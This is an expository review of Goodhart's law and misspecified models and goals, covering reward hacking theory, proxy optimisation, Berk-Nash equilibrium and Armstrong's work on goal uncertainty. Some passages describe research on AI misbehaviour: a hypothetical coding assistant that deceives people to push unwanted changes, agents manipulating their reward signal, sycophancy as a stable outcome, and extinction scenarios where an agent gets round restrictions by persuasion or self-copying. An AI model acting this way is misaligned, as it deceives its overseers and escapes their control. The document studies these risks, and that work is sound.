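People use Goodhart's law to describe both kinds of failure. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

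In regressional failure, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so choosing a high score also means choosing lucky noise. This is the optimiser's curse again. Manheim and Garrabrant write that this failure "cannot be avoided" with an inexact measure, but a better model does reduce it. Suppose the true values of the grower's seed varieties have a standard deviation of 1, and larger plots reduce the standard deviation of her errors from 1 to 0.5. A variety with an estimate of 2 is then worth 1.6 on average, compared with 1 for the smaller plots.

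Extremal failure happens when optimisation leads to conditions unlike those in which anyone observed the link. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into model insufficiency and change of regime. In model insufficiency, one relationship holds everywhere, but the agent has an oversimplified version that is nearly right in the familiar range. The grower's straight line is an example. A better model prevents this failure, and she could find one without leaving the familiar range. If she considered parabolas, a third measurement at a dose of 0.5 would identify the true curve.

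In a change of regime, the relationship itself changes beyond some point. For example, the relationship between wind speed and height changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, so someone who extrapolates from perfect measurements near the ground will still be wrong higher up. A better model would prevent this failure too, but data from the familiar range may not be enough to build one. If the grower's crop died suddenly at any dose above 5, she could not predict that from her measurements at lower doses.

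Causal failure occurs when the agent's own action breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, and builds so many that they change the wind. They say this requires no mistaken belief, since the model was right until the planner acted. But the model left out the effect of windmills on wind, and a planner who wants electricity would do better with a model that includes it. A better model doesn't help if the agent only wants a high score on the proxy. A teacher who only wants good marks on paper may write in higher ones, knowing that this teaches the students nothing.

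The best-known case in economics is the critique that Robert Lucas published in 1976. Economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and some concluded that a government could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unemployment is 6% minus half the amount by which inflation exceeds what people expect. As long as people expect 2% inflation, the data will exactly fit the line "unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation". A government that relies on this line will forecast 3% unemployment if it holds inflation at 8%, but unemployment will be 6% once people expect 8% inflation. Lucas accepted that such models could make good short-term forecasts, but he argued that this did not make them suitable for comparing policies, because people change how they make decisions when policy changes. The remedy here is a better model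 that includes people's expectations.

In adversarial failure, other agents break the link in pursuit of their own goals. According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Another agent can also do harm just by influencing which options are available. Suppose a seed merchant decides which varieties the grower may test, and some varieties do better on small plots than on whole fields. If he picks varieties that do this and also earn him a high margin, her trial will favour his profits over hers. She could correct for this if her model included the merchant's motives, but he could then change his tactics.

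### Redescribing a wrong model as a wrong goal

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* formally links the two problems, using a definition of reward hacking that Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022. Under this definition, reward hacking is the same reversal of ranking as model exploitation, but caused by a wrong reward function instead of a wrong world model.

The paper proves that every case of exploitation has a matching case of hacking. The proof uses visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is the sum of each visit count multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Suppose a wrong model ranks a worse policy above a better one. The proof subtracts the better policy's visit counts in the true environment from the worse policy's, and uses the differences as a new reward function. This function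 rewards whatever the worse policy does more often, so an agent with it will prefer the worse policy even with a perfect world model.

For example, the grower described earlier confuses a harmless farming method with one that has a 1% chance each year of ruining her soil. With an effective horizon of 10 years, the harmless method has a visit count of 10 on healthy soil, while the risky method has 9.17 on healthy soil and 0.83 on ruined soil. The new reward function therefore gives −10 for each year of harmless farming, 9.17 for each year of risky farming on healthy soil, and 0.83 for each year of risky farming on ruined soil. This makes the harmless method worth −100 and the risky one about 85, so someone with this strange goal and a perfect model would make the same choice as the grower.

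The result is limited because the new reward function reproduces one reversed pair, but not necessarily the rest of the wrong model's ranking. The construction also uses the wrong model only to pick that pair, and would work for any two policies with different visit counts.

Some wrong goals, however, have effects that no wrong model could produce. Suppose an agent should get a point each time it takes action A, but its reward function gives the point for action B instead. The agent will prefer always choosing B to always choosing A. With the correct reward function, no false prediction could cause this preference, because the reward depends only on the action, not on its consequences. Always choosing A would earn the maximum under every world model.

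The two problems also differ when an agent chooses from a finite list of policies. For rewards, an imperfect but safe proxy always exists, provided that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one straight line. If the true reward function is gradually changed into its exact opposite, every ranking has to flip along the way, and two policies tie just before the first flip. The reward function at that moment differs from the true one but ranks no pair the wrong way round. If the visit counts did lie on one line, the reward function at that moment would not distinguish between any of the policies. Skalse and colleagues, who first proved the result, overlooked this exception.

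This argument doesn't work for world models. A reward can be negative but a probability cannot, so a world model has no exact opposite, and nobody has found an equivalent guarantee for world models. Even for rewards, the guarantee has limited practical use. A designer who doesn't know the true reward function can't use it to find the safe proxy, and an agent might pick the worse of two tied policies.

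### Why a proxy can help at first and then do harm

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses visit counts to explain why the true reward sometimes rises and then falls as an agent optimises a proxy. If we treat visit counts as coordinates, each policy is a point, and the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how wrong the proxy is.

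An agent that optimises a proxy is like someone walking in a walled field. Suppose the proxy direction is due north and the true direction is 60 degrees east of north. Every 100 metres north takes the walker 50 metres in the true direction. He then reaches a wall that runs from south-east to north-west. He can get further north by following it, but every 100 metres along it takes him 71 metres north and 26 metres backwards in the true direction. If the true direction were only 30 degrees east of north, the same stretch of wall would take him 26 metres forwards. Whether optimisation does harm therefore depends on the walls as well as the proxy. The danger grows as he goes on, because each new wall turns his path further from north. With a wrong world model, he would make a different error, because he would be mistaken about where the walls are.

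Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy reward raises the true reward and then lowers it, using simulated grids, trees and random MDPs with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases as they increased the optimisation pressure. This figure doesn't show how often real proxies fail, because it depends on the mix of good and bad proxies they tested and counts even tiny falls. The falls were less severe when the agents were short-sighted, so a short horizon can help with a wrong goal as well as a wrong model.

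Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for stopping in time, for a designer who knows that the proxy is wrong by an angle of at most θ. The agent should stop when a step gains less than sin θ times what a step straight in the proxy direction would gain. Along the wall, the walker gains 0.71 metres north per metre. He should stop if the proxy could be wrong by 60 degrees (sin 60° is 0.87), but he can carry on if it is wrong by at most 30 degrees (sin 30° is 0.5). In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall. But it guards against the worst case within that angle, so it also stopped many agents too early. The average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment.

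### When better predictions don't help

Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk on her work at Google DeepMind, describes how her concern moved from wrong models to wrong goals. About ten years earlier, she had worried that a robot told to clean a room would clear away a house of cards because it had no way of knowing that anyone valued it. By 2024, a language model could correctly predict that the owner would want to keep the house of cards. But developers were training AI systems to satisfy a separate reward model, learned from human feedback, and had no reliable way to put the language model's knowledge into that reward model. Asking the language model directly what people want was also unreliable. In one of her examples, slightly rewording a moral question reversed the answer.

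Better predictions can make a wrong goal more dangerous. Dragan imagines a coding assistant that has learned to get as many of its changes as possible into a company's software, whether or not anyone wants them. If it wrongly predicts that people will approve, it has no reason to hide what it is doing, so they can correct it. If it correctly predicts that they will object, it can pursue its goal better by deceiving them.

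Improving an agent's model can also make a good goal ill-defined. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and objects in a model. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model is more accurate but may contain no clearly defined atoms. In that case, the agent can't tell which states satisfy its goal.

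De Blanc proposes translating the goal by finding the mapping between the two models that best lets each reproduce the other's predictions. He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places, then discovers it has five. The mapping matched the new right-hand end with the old one, so the agent still goes there. It matched the new middle place about equally with the two old inner places. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, it would have given full value to the new second place and about half to the middle one. The corridor is an easy case, because the agent can see when it is at either end. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it requires too much computation for large models.

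AIXI avoids ontological crises because its goal refers only to the reward signal it receives, which doesn't depend on the model it adopts. De Blanc objects that this signal is only a proxy for the changes people want in the world, and that the agent may try to manipulate the signal. An agent with this kind of goal is exposed to causal failure instead.

### Mistaking a person's beliefs for their goals

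An AI system that learns its goal from people's behaviour needs a model of how people behave, and an error in that model can give it the wrong goal. Suppose a machine watches the grower apply 10 units of fertiliser. If it assumes that she knows the true profit curve, it will infer that she doesn't care about profit, and perhaps that she enjoys spreading fertiliser. It can correctly infer that she wants profit if its model includes her belief that the curve is a straight line.

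In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in a machine's model of a person can lead it to infer a goal very different from the person's own. This can happen for any set of observed actions. However, the proof adjusts the person's behaviour at precisely those actions, which is unlikely to occur by accident.

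They also proved that the error in the inferred goal is limited when people's choices satisfy a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this condition rules out someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla but switches to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. The expected squared error in the inferred goal is at most 2/c times the error in the model of the person, where c measures how strongly the condition holds. In experiments with simulated biases and with data from real people, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the inferred goal.

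This limit applies to the numbers that describe the goal, not to the results of optimising it. Hong and colleagues point out that some environments greatly magnify small differences between reward functions. Optimising a goal that is almost right could therefore still produce very bad results.

Human biases may do less harm than wrong assumptions about them. Experiments in *Human irrationality* (2021) showed that treating every person as roughly rational reduced accuracy far more than the differences between biases did. A short-sighted person, for example, may take a small reward nearby without noticing a much larger one further away. A machine that assumes the person is roughly rational will infer that the two rewards are about equally good. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that much earlier work assumed that people's behaviour is fixed, although people learn. After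 losing 50 on her field, the grower will probably use less fertiliser next year, even though her goal hasn't changed.

Errors in a machine's model of the world can also cause errors in the goal it learns. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a machine that learns which of two sequences of events people prefer, but cannot observe the events fully. The machine uses its world model to work out what probably happened, so if the model is wrong, it may attribute people's preferences to the wrong features of those events. This error adds to the usual one from having too few comparisons, and more comparisons alone would not remove it.

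A learned goal can go wrong in the same way as the grower's straight line. In Dragan's example, an AI system uses a little persuasion during training, and people approve. The reward model may then learn that more persuasion is always better, because its training data included no examples of too much.

### Do inevitable errors call for a limit on optimisation?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, apply the same argument to errors in learning and errors in the goal, and hold that both are unavoidable in general-purpose AI. Training never produces a system that fully satisfies its objective, because the system's capacity, data and computing time are limited. The objective never fully captures what the developers want either, because human preferences are vague, context-dependent and often inconsistent. Maier and colleagues use the results about the tails of errors to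 argue that hard enough optimisation will plausibly make a system act against its developers' intentions. They call for a limit on optimisation because nobody can tell beforehand when this will happen, and a loss of control could be irreversible.

Some gap between intention and result seems inevitable, but it is much less clear that the gap leads to disaster. Maier and colleagues write that developers can avoid the worst outcome only if errors have a thinner tail than true values. But suppose true values and errors are independent and normal, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The errors then have the thicker tail, yet harder selection keeps raising the average true value of what is selected, without limit.

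Independent errors cannot make selection worse than random choice on average, so optimisation can make a system act against its developers' interests only if errors tend to be larger for worse options. This may well be common, but it doesn't follow from the existence of errors. Maier and colleagues partly acknowledge this gap in their argument by calling the harmful outcome a "plausible default" and noting that the results about tails cover only particular families of distributions.

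They also don't specify where to set the limit. They suggest stopping training early or restricting a system's capacity, but if nobody can locate the breaking point, nobody can know whether a given limit is below it. Karwowski and colleagues' rule gives an exact stopping point, but only if the designer knows how wrong the proxy could be.

### Can simple models show the worst outcomes?

Theorists usually study these failures in models simple enough to solve. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) doubt that such models can show how bad the worst case is. They consider the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true, but ask what a model would need to contain to test a typical argument for it.

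Kovarik and colleagues explain their method with an example in which Bob argues that a rocket pointed straight at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still cannot test his argument, however accurate it is in other ways. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a useful model of extreme optimisation must treat things like happiness as built up from simpler parts and include human extinction as a possible outcome. They also conclude that the agent in the model must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything and have some way around restrictions, such as persuading people or copying itself.

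Karwowski and colleagues' simulated grids fail these tests. Each reward is just a number attached to a square, and no square represents human extinction, so we can't tell from their measurements whether the worst case is mild or catastrophic.

A rigorous theoretical answer would also require experts to find near-optimal strategies in the model and prove that they are near-optimal. Each of the other requirements makes this harder, so there may be no model that is both informative and solvable. If so, current scientific methods might be unable to show whether the risk is real.

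Kovarik and colleagues do not prove that such a model is impossible, and they accept that researchers might make progress by studying parts of the question separately. Their demand for near-optimal strategies may also be too strict, because researchers can sometimes prove what an optimal strategy does without finding it. For example, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted features holds without anyone working out the best state for a particular world.

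## Does more experience correct the model?

The grower who expects to earn 40 and loses 50 instead is unlikely to repeat the mistake for long. An agent that faces the same decision many times can compare its predictions with the results and revise its model. A Bayesian agent normally finds the true model if that model is among its hypotheses and can be distinguished from the others using the data. But if none of its hypotheses is true, the agent can settle on a wrong model and keep it, however much data it collects.

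A Bayesian agent's predictions are still guaranteed to do nearly as well overall as its best hypothesis, but Demski and Garrabrant note that this doesn't stop its beliefs from swinging back and forth forever or ensure that its probabilities match actual frequencies. Its estimates of averages can also be arbitrarily bad, and it may be wrong about hidden variables and about what causes what.

### The closest wrong hypothesis

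The statistician Robert Berk worked out in 1966 what a Bayesian comes to believe when every hypothesis is false. His result covers data that don't depend on the agent's actions, such as the tosses of a coin. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, a survey of the research that followed, give a modern version. The agent becomes ever more certain that the answer lies among the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. If outcome y has true probability p(y), and a hypothesis gives it probability q(y), the divergence is the sum over all outcomes of

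p(y) × log[p(y) / q(y)]

This is how much worse the hypothesis scores than the true probabilities, on average per observation, when both are scored by the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened. It is zero only if the hypothesis is exactly right.

Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent thinks the chance of heads must be 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. The divergence from the fair coin (in natural logarithms) is 0.02 for 0.6 and 0.09 for 0.3, the next closest. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the evidence favours 0.6 over 0.3 by about 800 to 1, and further tosses make the agent more certain of 0.6.

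If a coin is fair but the agent's only hypotheses are that the probability of heads is 0.25 or 0.75, both fit equally well, and the agent's beliefs never settle. Each head triples the odds in favour of 0.75, and each tail divides them by three. A lead of 10 heads after 100 tosses is ordinary, but an agent that began with even odds would then favour 0.75 by 59,049 to 1. Later tosses will eventually make it just as sure of 0.25.

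The closest hypothesis may also be a poor guide to action, because the divergence ignores the stakes. Suppose a crop fails in 1% of years, and the remaining years are equally likely to be good or ordinary. One hypothesis correctly treats good and ordinary years as equally likely but puts the chance of failure at 0.1%. The other gets the chance of failure right but expects 60% of the remaining years to be good. The first has a divergence of 0.014 and the second 0.020, so a Bayesian with only these two hypotheses becomes certain that failure is ten times rarer than it is. She underestimates her average annual loss by 0.9 if a failure costs 100, and by 90 if it costs 10,000.

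### When choices decide the data

Berk's agent only observes, whereas the grower sees results only for the doses she applies. Suppose her profits also vary with the weather. She knows that an unfertilised field earns 10 on average, and she considers only straight lines that start there. Her spreader holds at most 3 units. At first she expects to earn 19 from a dose of 3, but she earns 13 on average. As she repeats that dose, her estimate of the slope falls from 3 towards 1, the only slope that predicts 13. A slope of 1 still implies that more fertiliser brings more profit, so she keeps applying 3. Her forecasts are now right on average, but she still earns 1 less every year than she would with a dose of 2.

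Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, named this kind of resting point. An action is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if the agent can hold a belief that meets two conditions:

- The action is the best one according to the belief.
- The belief includes only the hypotheses that are closest to the truth, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, for the data that the action produces.

An agent can have several of these equilibria or none. If the grower's spreader holds 10 units, she applies 10, loses about 50, concludes that the slope is about −6 and stops using fertiliser. Every line she considers predicts a profit of 10 at a dose of 0, so nothing she sees from then on can change her mind, and she earns 4 a year less than she would at the best dose.

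Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, prove that an agent's choices can settle only on a stricter kind of equilibrium, which they call uniform. If several hypotheses tie for the closest fit but predict different results for the chosen action, the agent's beliefs keep shifting between them, as with the coin. The agent then sticks to the action only if it is the best choice under each of those hypotheses.

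They also show which equilibria attract an agent that starts nearby. If an action is the only best choice under every belief about the closest hypotheses, some initial beliefs lead the agent to it with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The grower's dose of 3 meets this condition. Her dose of 0 does not, because a rising line fits an unfertilised field just as well as a falling one, so she stays at 0 only because of the beliefs she held when she reached it.

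Some agents never settle on one action. In an example that Esponda and Pouzo's survey takes from Nyarko (1991), a monopolist can charge a price of 2 or 10. He would sell 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so he should always charge 2 and take in 68. He believes that sales fall along a straight line as the price rises, but the lines he considers don't include the one through both points. While he charges 2, the line that fits best predicts 10 sales at the high price, which would bring in 100. When he tries the high price, he sees the results and returns to the low one. In the long run he charges 10 one time in 36, which costs him about 1.33 per period on average.

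*Convergence in models of misspecified learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2021) proves that beliefs and actions settle in a class of problems where both can vary continuously and a single number sums up the agent's belief. In all its examples, the final belief is false and the final action is not the best. In one example, the agent may end up overestimating or underestimating how effective a new fertiliser is, but in both cases underestimates what it is worth after the cost of using it.

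The theory also covers agents whose actions have lasting effects, as in the Markov decision processes used to study long plans. Esponda and Pouzo (2021), in *Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes*, show that Berk-Nash equilibrium describes long-run behaviour in these processes if any one of three conditions holds: the agent believes that the current state doesn't affect the next one, the data identify one closest model whatever the agent does, or the agent keeps visiting every state. If none holds, the equilibrium can wrongly describe the behaviour of even an agent whose model is correct.

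*Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies a related idea to AI systems, arguing that sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) can be a stable outcome when a system chooses rationally using a wrong model. The result is theoretical and concerns a simple model, but it suggests that further training on the same kind of feedback might not remove the behaviour.

### The overconfident learner

A false belief about one thing can corrupt what an agent learns about another. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, study an agent who is certain that he is more able than he is. In a simple case of their model, a manager's average output is

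a + b − (e − b)²/8

where a is his own ability, b is his assistant's ability, and e is how much work he hands over. He should hand over more to a better assistant, and the ideal e equals b. All three are measured from an ordinary level of 0. Both abilities are in fact 0, but the manager is sure that a = 1.

He starts with the correct belief that b = 0, so he sets e to 0 and expects an output of 1, but he gets 0. Since he never doubts his own ability, he solves 1 + b − b²/8 = 0 and concludes that b is about −0.90. He therefore hands over less work, which lowers output, and he blames his assistant for that too. The table assumes that he keeps to each choice long enough to learn its average output, then infers b from that result alone.

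| Round | Work handed over (e) | Average output | New belief about the assistant (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.90 |
| 2 | −0.90 | −0.10 | −1.10 |
| 3 | −1.10 | −0.15 | −1.15 |
| Long run | −1.17 | −0.17 | −1.17 |

He stops at −1.17 because he then expects an output of 1 − 1.17 = −0.17, which is what he gets. Heidhues and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on how output depends on the action, an agent who updates on all his past data also ends up at the point where his expectations match his results.

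He does worse because he can act on what he learns. If he had to keep e at 0, he would still underestimate his assistant, with a belief of −0.90, but output would stay at 0. His mistake gets worse when a bad choice of e causes a larger loss. If that loss is divided by 5 instead of 8, his belief settles at −1.38 and output at −0.38. Each misjudgment lowers output more, so he has to believe his assistant is even worse to explain the results.

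Underconfidence is much less harmful. A manager who believes that his own ability is −1 at first sees more output than he expected and concludes that b is 1.17. He then hands over too much work, output falls, and he lowers his estimate of b, which settles at 0.90 with an output of −0.10. In this type of problem, an underconfident agent never loses more than the amount by which he underrates himself, whereas an overconfident agent's loss can be many times his error.

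The false belief does no harm in the long run if output depends only on a combination of the two abilities, such as their sum. Suppose the manager's best level of effort depends only on the team's total ability. He still underrates his assistant, but by exactly as much as he overrates himself, so he gets the total right and works the right amount.

### Small errors with large costs

The manager's error about himself was large. In their survey, Esponda and Pouzo describe an example from Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023) in which a tiny error is enough. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent's ability is 0.2, but she is unsure whether it is 0.2 or 0.6. If she makes effort e, she succeeds with probability 0.31 + e × ability, but she thinks the probability is 0.30 + e × ability.

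At an effort of 0.5, she succeeds 41% of the time. Her model predicts 40% if her ability is low and 60% if it is high, so the evidence favours low ability, which is the truth. But effort is unpleasant, so she makes less of it as she becomes surer of her ability and has less to find out. At an effort of 0.02, she succeeds 31.4% of the time. The model now predicts 30.4% for low ability and 31.2% for high, so high ability fits better. She can therefore remain convinced that her ability is high, but not that it is low. Frick and colleagues prove that learning can fail this badly even when the error in the model is vanishingly small.

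Small errors can also be harmful when an agent has very many options. A learner often describes each option by a list of d features and estimates its value as a weighted sum of them. Suppose some set of weights gets every option's value right to within ε. A learner who knew those weights could pick the option with the highest estimate, and it would be worth at most 2ε less than the best option. But the learner has to find the weights by trying options, which can be extremely slow.

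Suppose a plan consists of 20 choices between left and right, which makes about a million possible paths. One path has a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0. Each path is described by a vector of 6,000 features, and a weighted sum of those features estimates its reward. With that many features, a million vectors of equal length can all be nearly at right angles to one another. Weights that point along the rewarded path's vector then give that path a value of 1 and every other path a value within 0.1 of zero, so the estimate is nearly right everywhere. But the learner needs about half a million attempts on average to find the rewarded path, because almost every path it tries has no reward and gives no hint of where the rewarded one is.

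Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that some problems require a number of attempts that grows exponentially with H, the number of steps in a plan. This happens if the error can be as large as about √(H/d), where d is the number of features in the agent's representation. It holds even if the agent knows exactly where each action leads and only has to learn the rewards.

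A learner that accepts a larger loss can avoid the long search. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) shows that a few well-chosen tests are enough to find an option within roughly ε√d of the best. With 400 features (d) and an error (ε) of 0.01, that is a loss of about 0.2, ignoring constants, compared with at most 0.02 for a learner that knew the right weights. *Near-optimal Representation Learning for Linear Bandits and Linear RL* (2021) proves that on some problems, the total loss of any method that learns as it goes includes a term proportional to time, the error and √d, so the average loss per step doesn't fall to zero.

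These are worst cases. The winning path is hard to find because the paths beside it give no reward, whereas the grower's profit changes gradually with the dose, so she learns something about nearby doses from each one she tries. Du and colleagues reply that their examples are not unusual, since a problem this hard exists for almost any choice of features. That shows that good features alone don't rule out such problems, but not that such problems are common.

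### Noticing that the model is wrong

The manager could discover his mistake by going back to e = 0. Once he believes that b is −1.17, he expects an output of −0.34 there, but he would get 0. Heidhues and colleagues point out that an agent who had to keep alternating between two actions would see that his model misjudges the difference between them. An agent who chooses freely varies his actions too little to see this, so his prediction errors look just like the random noise he expects, even after unlimited data.

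People sometimes question the belief that misleads them. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* (Götte and Kozakiewicz, 2022) tested the theory on 171 people, mostly university students. Each took an intelligence test and then had four attempts to guess a hidden whole number between −10 and 10. In the main version, the feedback after each guess depended on the guess, the hidden number and the person's rank in the test. Overconfident people's guesses got worse with feedback, as the theory predicts, and the effect was stronger in people who were more overconfident. Repeated guessing alone doesn't explain this, because a control group whose feedback didn't depend on their guesses behaved significantly differently.

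The effect was smaller than predicted, because some people revised their view of their own ability. The share with an accurate view rose from 7.6% to 25%, though almost 80% of the overconfident people stayed overconfident. In a second experiment with 155 people, the feedback depended on a stranger's test rank instead, and overconfidence led to smaller errors in people's guesses. People were more willing to lower their opinion of the stranger than of themselves, so part of the failure came from a reluctance that an agent without an ego might not share.

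*Essays on Learning* (Ba, 2023) also studies an agent who switches to a rival model once it fits the data sufficiently better. Some wrong models can persist against many rivals, including the correct model, even with infinite data. Whether a model persists depends on how accurately it predicts the results the agent sees in equilibrium, and on how tightly the agent's initial beliefs cluster around that equilibrium. A simple wrong model with firmly held beliefs can even outlast a correct one.

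With a spreader that holds 3 units, the grower may never correct her wrong model. Her line and the true curve both predict an average profit of 13 at a dose of 3, so further years at that dose give her no evidence for choosing between them. Her few early results at other doses favour the curve, but if they aren't enough to make her switch to it now, more years at 3 won't change that.

Caring about the future doesn't necessarily make an agent explore. Esponda and Pouzo's survey shows that once an agent's choices have settled and its remaining hypotheses agree about the results of those choices, it expects to learn nothing more from them. A patient agent then settles at the same kind of equilibrium as one that cares only about the present. In other problems, patient agents always see some benefit in experimenting again, so they never settle, even where impatient agents would.

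Exploration also helps little if the agent won't consider other models. Suppose the grower with the larger spreader tests doses spread evenly from 0 to 10. The straight line closest to her results has a slope of −3.5, so she still decides to use no fertiliser. If she also considered parabolas, the same trial would lead her to the true curve, but its plots would lose about 3 on average. Tests spread between 0 and 3 would work just as well and earn an average of 13.

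## Does representing uncertainty solve the problem?

The grower could also list several models, give each a probability, and choose the dose with the highest average profit across them. Suppose she considers both the straight line, 10 + 3x, and the true curve, 10 + 4x − x². Both fit her measurements at doses of 0 and 1. Her choice now depends on how probable she thinks the curve is:

| Probability she gives the curve | Dose chosen | Expected profit | Actual profit |
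|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 40 | −50 |
| 10% | 10 | 31 | −50 |
| 20% | 8 | 22.8 | −22 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 16.1 | 11.75 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 14.5 | 13.9 |

She expects too much in every row, because the curve is correct here. But suppose she farms many fields, and the line is right for half of them and the curve for the other half. If she gives each a probability of 50%, she applies 3.5 everywhere. She earns 20.5 on half the fields and 11.75 on the rest, which averages 16.1 and matches her forecast. No other dose would earn more on average, unless she could tell the fields apart.

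The optimistic case for representing uncertainty is that an agent with the right probabilities has already discounted its errors, like the grower who halved her seed estimates. The *AISC team report* (2023), from a project at the research programme AI Safety Camp, gives a general proof that if true values follow the probabilities the agent assigns after seeing its evidence, its estimate for the option it chooses is right on average, however many options it compares.

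### Giving an agent doubts about its goal

In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019), Stuart Armstrong applies this idea to wrong goals. He contrasts AI systems with managers whose pay depends on their company's share price. A manager has his own aims and could exploit a vague target, but designers choose an AI system's aims, so they can give it their best description of the goal along with their doubts about that description.

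In Armstrong's example, a robot has to cross a grid to reach a flag. If its designers penalise it only for running over a baby, it goes round the baby and smashes some vases. Armstrong proposes that the robot treat the baby as one example of the things people value. If it assumes that people value about one in six types of object, each a tenth as much as the baby, it has a reason to avoid objects that nobody mentioned. It could also correct for its designers' overconfidence. If they first say one in twelve, then one in nine after some breakages, then one in six, the robot can notice that they keep underestimating and go straight to the right figure of one in three.

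An agent's uncertainty about its proxy does not change its behaviour if that uncertainty is perfectly balanced. In *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), Armstrong considers an agent that thinks every possible error in its proxy is exactly as likely as the opposite error. The errors cancel out on average, so the agent still maximises the proxy.

Armstrong points out that people who worry about Goodhart's law don't consider an error in the proxy and its opposite equally likely. Suppose a factory's owner wants nails, but the proxy counts straight pieces of metal. The error is the number of nails minus the number of pieces. If the error were reversed, the owner would want twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, which is absurd. Anyone who fears that the factory will produce useless metal therefore already knows something about the true goal, and could tell the agent.

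Armstrong shows that the errors stop cancelling even if an agent knows only that maximising the proxy is worse than carrying on as before. But a commenter objected that the agent could find a very different plan that also scores very highly on the proxy, and this knowledge would not count against it. A slightly different plan can cause the same problem. If the grower learns only that a dose of 10 is worse than none, she might apply 9.9 and lose 48.

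### When an agent serves only one of two possible goals

Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, describes a robot that should stand on either a left-hand or a right-hand square. It gives the left a 50.1% probability of being the correct one, so it goes there and stays forever. Armstrong defends this apparent failure by arguing that even someone who wanted the robot on the right could have accepted the rule beforehand. If both goals were equally likely to end up with the higher probability, following the more probable one would be better than walking back and forth, which wastes turns.

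The result depends on how quickly extra effort loses its value. Suppose an agent has 100 hours to divide between two tasks, and its owner cares about only one of them. The agent thinks there is a 50.1% chance that the owner cares about the first. If every hour on the right task is worth 1, an hour on the first task is worth 0.501 on average and an hour on the second 0.499, so the agent spends all 100 hours on the first.

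If the value is instead the square root of the hours spent, the best split is 50.2 hours to 49.8. The owner then gets about 71% of the maximum, whichever task she cares about. But if the agent is 90% sure that she cares about the first task, it spends only 1.2 hours on the second, which gives her 11% of the maximum if she cares about the second.

Armstrong uses returns that diminish much more slowly. After n turns on a square, the next turn there earns 1/(log(n) + 1). He concludes that the robot will return to both squares infinitely often, as long as it gives both goals some probability. This protection can be weak, because with natural logarithms, a robot that gives the second goal a probability of 1% would stay on its first square for about 10⁴² turns before trying the other.

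He thinks people fear the one-sided outcome because they know that their own goals have diminishing returns. A world with twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as one with both. He concludes that Goodhart's law is not much of a worry if four conditions hold:

- The agent averages over the possible goals instead of adopting the most probable one.
- The true goal is among them, and the agent doesn't give it too low a probability just because it is complicated.
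- All the goals are on comparable scales. Otherwise, a goal with a probability of 1% that awards 1,000 points an hour would outweigh a 99% probable goal that awards 1.
- The goals include any diminishing returns.

Armstrong considers the second condition the hardest to meet. He adds that the result also depends on the available options. If the robot could stand on a square worth 0.7 under one goal and 0.5 under the other, it would choose that compromise. But it would also choose a square worth 1.5 under the more probable goal and −0.1 under the other, which would do harm if the less probable goal is the true one.

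### Is an average of wrong models any safer?

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski replies to Armstrong and withdraws his own earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning overcomes regressional failure, the kind that comes from random noise. He begins with the intuition that if a roughly correct function is unsafe to maximise, an average of several such functions should be unsafe too, because the average is also only roughly correct. The average may withstand more optimisation pressure, but he expects it to break down about as badly in the end.

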